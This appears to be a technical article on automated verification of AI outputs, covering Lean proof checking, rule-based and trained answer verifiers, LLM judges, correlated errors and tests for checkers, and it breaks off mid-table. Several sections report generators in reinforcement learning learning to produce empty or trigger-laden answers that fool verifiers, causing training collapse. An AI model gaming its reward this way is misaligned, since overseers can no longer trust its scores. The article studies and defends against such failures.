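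The largest test of this system came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which did not require anyone to understand the proof's ideas first.

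### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel establishes that a proof proves a particular formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

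This slip is harmless, since no one can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous because Lean will accept the proof. The Lean statement can also differ from the paper's theorem by choice or because the work is unfinished. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean could easily assume it did.

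If a system writes both the formal statement and the proof, and keeps trying until Lean accepts them, it may return the first easy misstatement of the problem that it can prove. The false acceptance rate is then above zero, even if Lean's kernel has no errors. Finalizing the statement before the search begins, or comparing the proved theorem with a trusted version afterwards, addresses this.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the second option was straightforward because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of it that experts had examined. The Lean and Mathlib communities put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

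Other theorems need definitions that Mathlib does not yet have. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The author considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. An error that left a group out of the list would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But if an error in a definition made the theorem weaker, the proof would still pass, and only a reader who compared the definitions with the mathematics would find the error.

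## Verifiers that supply the reward in training

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier chose among finished proofs and also provided the scores used to train the generator. Most training of this kind uses a simpler verdict that covers only the final answer. Researchers call this simpler method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and developers have used it to build most open models that reason at length before answering.

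### From verdict to reward

The generator writes several answers to a problem that has a reference answer. The verifier extracts the final answer from each, compares it with the reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This verdict is the reward. A training algorithm then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

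adjustment = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the generator writes eight answers and two are correct. With a perfect verifier, the correct answers get an adjustment of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted answers get +1.29, so training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correct answers. If all eight get the same verdict, the generator learns nothing from the problem.

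A fixed test set shows how a verifier grades the answers in that set, but training changes the answers that the generator produces. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones in a test, but would accept a certain meaningless string 30% of the time. The test doesn't reveal this flaw because the string isn't in the test set. On a problem that the generator solves 10% of the time, a genuine attempt earns an average reward of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 0.11, while the string earns 0.30. Once the generator produces the string by chance, training makes it more common. If the generator eventually produces only the string, the false acceptance rate on that problem rises from 2% to 30%, and no answer is correct.

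On a problem that the generator solves half the time, genuine attempts earn an average reward of about 0.49, which is more than the string earns. The weakness therefore matters most on hard problems, and only if the generator sometimes produces the string.

### Rules that compare mathematical answers

Many developers use a rule-based verifier, a program that checks answers with hand-written rules. Math-Verify, from the company Hugging Face, converts the model's answer and the reference answer into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested Math-Verify and two similar programs on a strong open model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. About 99% or more of the answers the programs accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers on average, and 35% to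 58% on a set of general science questions. One program rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. The programs also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, since those models solved more problems whose answers can take many forms.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) examined answers that are harder to compare, such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They took 200 answers on which Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed about whether the answer matched the reference. Math-Verify had accepted 100 of them and o3 the other 100. Two people labelled each answer, and the 168 on which they agreed make up Principia VerifyBench. The annotators sided with o3 on 94% of these and with Math-Verify on 6%.

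Some of Math-Verify's errors were trivial. For example, it failed to match −4ni with −4in because the two answers had the symbols in a different order and wrote the imaginary unit differently. The test includes only answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, so Math-Verify's 6% isn't an estimate of its general accuracy, and the test can't reveal mistakes that the two share.

The published precision and true acceptance rate imply that Math-Verify wrongly rejected 70 answers and wrongly accepted 88, so a rule-based verifier's near-perfect precision on simple answers may not extend to complicated ones. The sample doesn't show how common wrong acceptances are, because the researchers deliberately collected disagreements in both directions.

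### CompassVerifier and AutoVerifier

A trained verifier can learn to recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers. For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Three small language models judged each response, and the researchers discarded as too easy those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged each remaining response several times with different prompts. If its verdicts agreed, the response went into the training data. People labelled the responses on which its verdicts differed, and these supplied most of VerifierBench, a test set of 2,817 responses.

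The researchers added rewritten formulas to the training data to teach the verifier to accept equivalent forms. They also had experts review 5,000 labelled examples, then grouped the errors into more than 20 types and wrote new examples of each. One lesson was that an unsimplified formula can be a correct answer to most questions, but not to one that asks the solver to simplify. Together, the two additions raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on the test set from 84.0% to 87.5%.

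The largest version of CompassVerifier, with 32 billion parameters, scored 90.8% on VerifierBench, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1. It did best on knowledge questions (95.1%) and worst on mathematics (84.1%). VerifierBench is harder than ordinary grading because it consists of responses that were difficult for other models to judge. It also includes responses that are cut off, endlessly repetitive or otherwise unusable. CompassVerifier can label these "invalid", which is useful in training because a generator might otherwise earn rewards for them.

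CompassVerifier stores what it has learned about equivalence in its parameters, where nobody can read or edit it. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) turn some of that knowledge into code in *AutoVerifier*. They run a verifier on 5,000 labelled examples and group the verifier's recurring mistakes. For each group, GPT-5.5 drafts a rule card that states when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to abstain. The card also lists examples that support the rule and similar cases where it should not apply.

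A rule that ordinary code can carry out becomes a small program that returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The system adds the program only if it makes no new mistakes on the 5,000 examples. Rules that need judgment go into a language model's prompt. One program handles a question that asks for a torque in newton metres, with "6.79Nm" as the reference answer. It accepts "6.79" because the question gives the unit, but abstains if the response contains several final numbers.

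AutoVerifier runs its programs first on each new answer, and GPT-5.4-Mini judges the answer only if they all abstain. Accuracy averaged 93.05% over four benchmarks, compared with 91.29% for the same model and prompt without the programs. The programs decided 32% of the cases, and their verdicts always matched the benchmark labels. Much of the remaining error may come from the labels, since the researchers examined 80 remaining disagreements and attributed 53 to annotation problems or ambiguity and 27 to the verifier.

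A developer can read these programs before training and look for wrong answers that the programs would accept. But a language model still decides two thirds of the cases, and the published results cover only fixed benchmarks.

### Test scores and results in training

Liu and colleagues used CompassVerifier in training. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model. Before training, it solved 2.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. With rewards from Math-Verify, the score rose to 8.9%. The table shows the results with five language models as verifiers.

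| Verifier | Accuracy on VerifierBench | AIME 2024 score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 19.8% |
| Tencent's 7B verifier | 78.5% | 17.4% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 21.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 21.2% |

All five did far better than Math-Verify, but their accuracy on VerifierBench was a poor predictor of which was most useful. CompassVerifier-32B was 27 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B, yet the generator trained with it scored less than two points higher. The hard cases in VerifierBench are probably rare in training, and a generator can learn from the many cases that both verifiers get right.

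None of these runs is reported to have collapsed, but Huang and colleagues did observe collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify alone and with several hybrid verifiers. In a hybrid, Math-Verify grades first, and a language model rechecks the answers Math-Verify rejects. This recovers many correct answers, but it does not protect against meaningless ones, because those also go to the language model after Math-Verify rejects them.

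The language models were a general 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a copy of it that the researchers fine-tuned on about 20,000 verification examples, and two models that other groups had trained, general-verifier and xVerify-3B. The columns on precision and true acceptance cover only answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The fake-answer column gives the highest acceptance rate among six kinds of answer designed to fool a verifier.

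| Second verifier | Precision | True acceptance rate | Fake answers accepted | AIME 2024 score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 68% | 49% | 25.5% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 35.0% | 17.8% |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 28.5% | 18.4% |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 1.1% | 21.7% |

Fine-tuning improved the DeepSeek model on the fixed test but made it a worse source of reward in training. After about 450 steps, the rewards from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same generator eventually fell steeply. The generator had learned to write answers with no mathematical content. The damage was greater than the table suggests, because the table shows the run's best score, from before the collapse. Averaged over six benchmarks, that score was 55.6%, compared with 55.0% for Math-Verify alone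 and 57.3% for the untuned DeepSeek model.

The same happened on a second mathematics dataset, where training with the fine-tuned verifier gave an average of 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for Math-Verify alone and 60.6% for general-verifier. It also happened on science questions, where the generator's score fell slightly, from 36.4% before training to 35.9% after.

General-verifier scored best on the fixed test and xVerify-3B came second, and both stayed reliable in these mathematics runs. The average reward from xVerify-3B stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o-based figure throughout. Accurate verifiers can therefore work in training, but accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show which ones will fail.

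The fake answers were a better but imperfect warning. The fine-tuned verifier, which accepted the most of them, collapsed, while xVerify-3B accepted almost none and held up. But the untuned DeepSeek model also held up, despite accepting up to a quarter. Huang and colleagues suggest that their generator wasn't strong enough to exploit that model's weaknesses, so a stronger generator might.

One recommendation is to use verifiers that return a verdict directly, as xVerify-3B does, rather than those that write out their reasoning first, because an answer can steer the written reasoning towards a wrong verdict. The evidence is limited, since only one training run used a verifier of this kind.

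### Errors that slow learning and errors that derail it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right. A correct answer then earns an average reward of t, the true acceptance rate, and a wrong one earns f, the false acceptance rate. If w is the probability that the generator answers a problem wrongly, their simplest model of GRPO gives:

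rate of change of w = −η × (t − f) × w²(1 − w)² / σ

Here η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so the direction of learning depends only on t − f. If t is greater than f, the generator improves and in theory eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier, though with t − f = 0.5 it needs about twice as many steps. If t equals f, the generator learns nothing, and if t is smaller, it gets worse. A generator that never solves the problem (w = 1) can't improve even with a perfect verifier.

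The best verifier for filtering answers may not be the best for training. If t is the share of correct answers a verifier accepts and f is the share of incorrect answers it accepts, precision depends on the ratio t/f rather than the difference t − f. A strict verifier with t = 0.50 and f = 0.01 has a ratio of 50 and a difference of 0.49. A more lenient one with t = 0.95 and f = 0.10 has a ratio of 9.5 and a difference of 0.85. The strict verifier is better for choosing which answers to display, but if the errors are random, the lenient one should train a generator faster because its difference is larger.

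In practice, training stops before the generator has caught up, and wrong acceptances then do more harm than wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi report figures from Rad and colleagues' experiments on programming tasks. With t − f = 0.3, the generator scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the verifier made no errors.

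Some generators seem to tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory doesn't predict. Qwen models may be a special case. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, perhaps partly because it had already been trained on the benchmark's problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a generator, 44 use a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance may not extend to other models.

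As Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues made a verifier for arithmetic problems accept certain wrong answers, to measure the damage when a generator learns to trigger such errors. With correct rewards, the generator reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing a certain word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a different trigger, it stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such losses, because it brought too little reward compared with correct answers. The loss depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the generator produced it at the start, as with the meaningless string above.

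Wrong acceptances that follow no simple pattern are less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests pass some faulty programs. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training in any of three model families, and in one it shrank. Each set of tests has its own gaps, so a generator that exploits one gap gains little on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2 points.

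Wrong rejections usually do limited harm. In one set of 226,000 rejected answers that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% were correct, but restoring the missing rewards raised the generator's final score only from 51.8 to 54.5. A generator can also learn to avoid wrong rejections, as one did by switching to Chinese when its verifier rejected answers in English.

Random errors do not easily explain Aggarwal and colleagues' training results. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with complicated answers, in separate runs with three verifiers. Its average benchmark score rose from 13.3 to 16.3 with Math-Verify and to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, but fell to 9.5 with general-verifier.

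General-verifier agreed with people on 83% of Principia VerifyBench, far more than Math-Verify did. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 93% of matching answers and 15% of non-matching answers, compared with 92% and 2% for GPT-OSS-120B. When general-verifier was used in training, the generator's score on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. Random errors at those rates should have slowed training only slightly.

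Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. More specifically, the damage may have occurred because the generator found wrong answers that general-verifier accepted, which would fit that verifier's poor record with fake answers. When the researchers used problems with mostly numerical answers, general-verifier did no harm, and the three verifiers produced average scores between 28.7 and 30.5. Correct answers to such problems are easier to produce and recognise, so a generator gains less from fooling the verifier.

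### Training verifiers to reject empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many language-model judges, including leading commercial ones, sometimes accepted responses with no content even when shown the reference answer. To fix this, they took 20,000 questions from an existing training set and had a model write solutions. They kept only the first sentence of each, which typically announces what the solution will do without solving anything, and labelled it as wrong. They then trained new judges on these examples and the original 160,000.

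The new judges rarely or never accepted the empty test responses, none of which had appeared in the training data. They also did not become too strict. On ordinary answers, the smaller judge agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.90.

According to Gupta and Joshi, this repair has been tested only on fixed sets of responses, but another group tried a similar one during training. Eight runs across two datasets had collapsed because the generator learned to produce wrong answers that the judges accepted, and the repair prevented this in all eight. A new search still found inputs that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Negative examples remove the weaknesses they cover and some similar ones, but a generator that keeps training may find others.

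Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to delay progress rather than stall it, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the generator kept producing the trigger.

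## Judges that grade models as strong as themselves

Oversight most needs judges for new generators, which may be better than any model available to check them. A weaker judge can rank such models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model A gets those 80 right and 10 of the others. Model B gets all 100 right. Model A agrees with the judge on 90 questions, the 80 they both got right and the 10 they both got wrong. Model B agrees with the judge on only 80, so the judge ranks it below Model A even though it made no mistakes.

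Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge grading models against its own answers always reverses their ranking if every model is right on all the questions the judge gets right. Real models don't fully meet that condition, but when the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade ten leading models on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled, even though 79% of those answers were right. Which questions a judge gets wrong can matter more than how many, since a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random kept the ranking almost intact.

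### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

A developer can measure a judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it. Suppose a judge accepts 82% of 10,000 answers from a new model. People label another 500 answers and find 78% correct, while the judge accepts 83% of the same 500. The judge's score was 5 points too high on the sample, so the corrected score is 77%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right score on average, even if the judge is very biased.

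The correction rests on only 500 labels, though, so chance affects it too. How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the true labels. If judge verdicts are plentiful and the developer gives them the best possible weight, n human labels are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels would be without a judge. The share of labels saved is therefore ρ². Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with correct-or-incorrect verdicts, unless it also models how the verdicts depend on the question.

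Their main theorem concerns a judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, even if it grades millions of answers.

When a judge grades the model, the labels are used to estimate how often the judge's verdicts are wrong, rather than how often the model is wrong. If the judge errs at least as often as the model, its error rate is no easier to estimate than the model's. The gain from using the judge then comes from combining two estimates of similar quality, which is at most equivalent to doubling the labeled data.

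The table shows this calculation for three judges that grade 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. Each judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time.

| | Judge catches every error | Judge misses half the errors | Judge accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 900 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Human labels saved | 44% | 20% | 0% |

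A judge saves close to half of the labels only if it catches every error and the model is nearly always right. It saves far fewer if it accepts the model's errors because it makes them too. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that is right only where the model is also right gives the same wrong answer every time the model errs. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge can save at most 11% of the labels.

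The theorem assumes that people label a random sample and that judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. If judging is easier, the limit is looser. If a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, each human label could in principle be worth up to 20 labels.

In practice the savings were usually below the limit. On MMLU, with GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama 3 70B as judges, the value of the labels doubled only when the judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On TruthfulQA it did not double even when the strongest model in the test judged the weakest. These judges graded by comparing answers with their own, so these results don't cover a judge that checks better than it answers. But the value of the labels didn't double on MT-Bench either, where GPT-4 chose the better of two responses.

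Later work refines the method but still needs human labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that when comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the judge's score differences and people's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to look for a squared correlation (ρ²) of at least 0.4, which made human labels worth about 1.5 times as much. Choosing which answers people label can get more from the same budget, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) finds that researchers must keep collecting human labels for as long as the judge is imperfect.

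### How similar two models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how much more two models agree than their accuracy predicts:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they answered independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, they would both be right on 64% of the questions by chance and pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. The full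 measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options don't count as disagreeing completely.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without reference answers. They measured similarity between models separately, on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

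Across all the models, the scores a judge gave had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to the judge. Part of this is legitimate, because better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine judges. This doesn't show that similarity causes the favouritism. Showing that would require making a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities, and Goel and colleagues know of no way to do that.

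They also compared 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger collection. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When one model's answers were used as the answer key, scores were too high for weaker models, especially related ones, and too low for stronger models.

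Those models are old, but recent judges show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. Item difficulty, as measured by the small models, explained almost none of this.

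### When the generator makes the judge's mistakes

A judge can have a low overall error rate and still accept many of the mistakes it would make itself. Suppose a developer tests a judge on 1,000 wrong answers from many generators, and the judge rejects 900. The judge would have given 100 of the 1,000 answers itself if asked the question. It rejects only 50 of those 100, but 850 of the remaining 900. Its false acceptance rate is 10% overall, 50% on the mistakes it shares and 5.6% on the rest.

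The developer then uses the judge on a generator that is more similar to it. The table assumes that the judge accepts 95% of correct answers. The last two columns give the precision on easy questions, which the generator gets right 80% of the time, and on hard questions, which it gets right 20% of the time.

| Generator's mistakes that the judge shares | False acceptance rate | Precision, easy questions | Precision, hard questions |
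|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 97% | 70% |
| 30% | 19% | 95% | 56% |
| 60% | 32% | 92% | 42% |
| 90% | 46% | 89% | 34% |

The loss is tolerable on easy questions. On hard ones, an accepted answer goes from probably right to probably wrong, even though the judge hasn't changed. At 60% overlap, the judge would itself have given 93% of the wrong answers it accepts, so asking it to check again is unlikely to help.

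*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) measured this effect in six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. The corresponding ratio in the worked example is 17, so its judge favors its own answers more than any of these six did. But the real judges were far more lenient, accepting 71% of their own wrong answers on average.

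Strong generators' errors are harder to catch, even for an unrelated judge, so checking helps weak generators more. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 closed about three quarters of its gap to the 27-billion-parameter version when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

### Judges from other families

If shared mistakes are the problem, a judge that makes different ones should help. Lu and colleagues' comparison of 37 models supports this. Checking improved accuracy most when the judge came from a different model family than the solver, and the improvement shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Training models to reason made them better judges of other families' answers but more likely to accept their own wrong ones. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because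 they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions.

A different company's name is a weak guarantee, however. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Between a leading judge and a small open one, it was only 0.07. The number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth is roughly

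n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Six leading judges were worth 1.9 independent ones, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. More independence did not always mean better verdicts. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time on one dataset, behind the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, but led by 71.3% to 68.0% on a dataset about safety.

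Other panels have had mixed results too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on textual entailment and found that they were worth about two independent votes. The best single judge did as well as the panel or better. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time on one of the tests, though people also disagree about many of its items. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, found that 21 judge configurations were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each of its members. A panel can therefore be useful, but agreement among its judges is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges would be.

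### More computation

Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from the same judge can make its acceptances less reliable, because the vote will almost always accept a wrong answer that the judge accepts more than half the time. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time. It accepts a fifth of the wrong answers 60% of the time each, and never accepts the rest. A single verdict accepts 90% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones on average, while a majority vote over very many verdicts accepts 100% and 20%. If half the answers are correct, precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) falls from 88% to 83%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that precision falls when voting increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Real judges met this condition on a mathematics benchmark but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

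Having the model solve the problem from scratch doesn't reliably help either. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model the question again, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a decision model, which is a cheaper kind of checker. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort.

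How a model uses extra computation seems to matter more than how much it uses. Jin and colleagues also had the model produce a rival answer and identify a visible detail that would decide between the two. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and its observation determined the verdict. This lowered the false acceptance rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the candidate answer. The same model performed every step, so asking a narrower question can separate some of the judge's errors from the answerer's without a second model.

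### References and tools

Evidence from outside the judge separates errors more thoroughly. In Han and colleagues' solar-cell tests, Claude Opus 5.5 avoided some of its wrong acceptances when it saw the database queries, and nearly all of them when it had a reference answer. Someone has to supply each reference, but the same reference can be used to grade any number of models, whereas prediction-powered inference needs labels for each new model's own answers. A reference also makes judging easier than answering, so the limit of half the labels no longer applies.

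Long reports and coding sessions have no single right answer, so people can write specific requirements to grade them against instead. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had judges check an AI agent's work against one such requirement at a time. On research reports, the best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, about the same as human annotators (94.5%). On coding sessions, which were about seven times as long, the best judge scored 89.4% and people 90.5%. These are strong results for judges about as capable as the agents they grade, but they cover only requirements that people wrote down, and the researchers had removed any that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

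Tools can replace part of the judge's opinion with an observation. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that build their verdicts from explicit checks instead of giving an opinion on the material supplied. The extreme case is Lean's kernel, which checks proofs by fixed rules and shares no mistakes with any language model. Most tools check less. Program tests, for example, miss some faults, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* confirms on three programming benchmarks that faulty programs from stronger generators are more likely to pass. When the verifier returns a score instead of a pass or fail, the paper attributes this higher pass rate to the pass mark, which a developer can reset for each new generator using some labelled answers from it.

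## How to test a checker before relying on it

A checker can do well on an ordinary test because it was trained on the questions or because the wrong answers are easy to spot. Each test in the table rules out one of these explanations for a good score. The tests are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so a developer can drop a bad checker early.

| Test | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|
| New questions as well as new systems | The checker only recognises answers to questions it trained on |
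| One input removed at a time | The checker reaches its verdicts without using the evidence |
| True rewordings paired with small factual changes | The checker accepts anything that resembles a correct answer |
| Swapped references | The checker relies on a different source from the one intended |
| Answers from stronger generators | The checker catches only the crude mistakes of weak systems |
| Answers selected or trained to pass | A search of that size easily finds wrong answers that the checker accepts |

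The model version, prompt and pass mark must stay the same throughout. The labels should come from people who look up the facts without seeing the checker's verdicts. Matching answers to a reference list is a poor substitute, because such lists omit many correct answers. For each test, the developer should record the true acceptance rate and the false acceptance rate separately.

### New questions and missing inputs

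The first test compares the checker's accuracy on questions it trained on with its accuracy on new ones, using answers from systems it has never graded. Suppose it scores 95% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, and always giving the same verdict would score 75% on both. The checker's advantage over that baseline falls from 20 points on the old questions to 5 on the new ones. Two questions about the same fact should both be in the training set or both be in the test set, because a label for one can reveal the label for the other. For a general language model, whose training data is usually secret, the developer can write new questions or ask about events after the training data ends.

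In the second test, the developer runs the checker on the same answers again without the question, then without the reference or source, then without the candidate's working. If accuracy hardly falls without the source, the checker probably wasn't using it, like the models that judged claims by their phrasing. But deleting an input also makes the prompt unusual, which can lower accuracy even if the checker wasn't using that input. Replacing the source with one on a different topic avoids this problem, and a checker that uses sources should then stop finding support for the answer. Even a checker that passes may be using the source only to look for shared words.

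### One faithful paraphrase and four corruptions

A developer can test whether a checker's verdicts depend on an answer's content by pairing a reworded correct answer with a wrong one that differs in a single fact. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) built a graded version of this test in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?").

A language model first paraphrases a reference answer to produce version A0. A program then marks factual phrases in A0, such as names, quantities and descriptions, leaving out the subject of the sentence and anything already in the question. The language model ranks these phrases by importance, and the program divides the top ones, for example the top 80%, into four groups that each mix more and less important phrases. Finally, the language model changes one group at a time into something plausible but wrong. A1 contains the first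 group of changes, A2 the first two, and so on up to A4.

One question is which country the United States won its independence from. A0 is a paragraph about Independence Day. A1 moves the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and A2 also changes the year to 1781. In A3 the federal holiday becomes an unofficial event, and in A4 British rule becomes Spanish rule. A checker that looks only for the country would accept A1 to A3, because the country is wrong only in A4. That is reasonable if its task is to grade the answer to the question, but the test is meant for checkers that have to check everything an answer states.

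Two evaluators compared the program's versions with ones a human expert wrote for 20 questions, without knowing which were which. They had no clear preference in 82.5% of the 80 pairs of corrupted answers, and on average they slightly preferred the program's.

For the main experiment, Gharsallah and colleagues made 500 answers from 100 questions in Natural Questions. Six open models acted as judges and scored each answer directly. The other methods worked claim by claim. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating language models, splits the answer and the reference answer into single claims, checks which claims in each text the other supports, and combines the results into one score. The researchers also tried a cheaper variant, in which an open model splits the text and a small entailment model compares the claims.

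The table shows how closely the scores followed the number of corruptions. A Kendall value of −1 means the score fell with every added group of corruptions, and a Pearson value of −1 means it also fell in equal steps.

| Method | Model | Kendall | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
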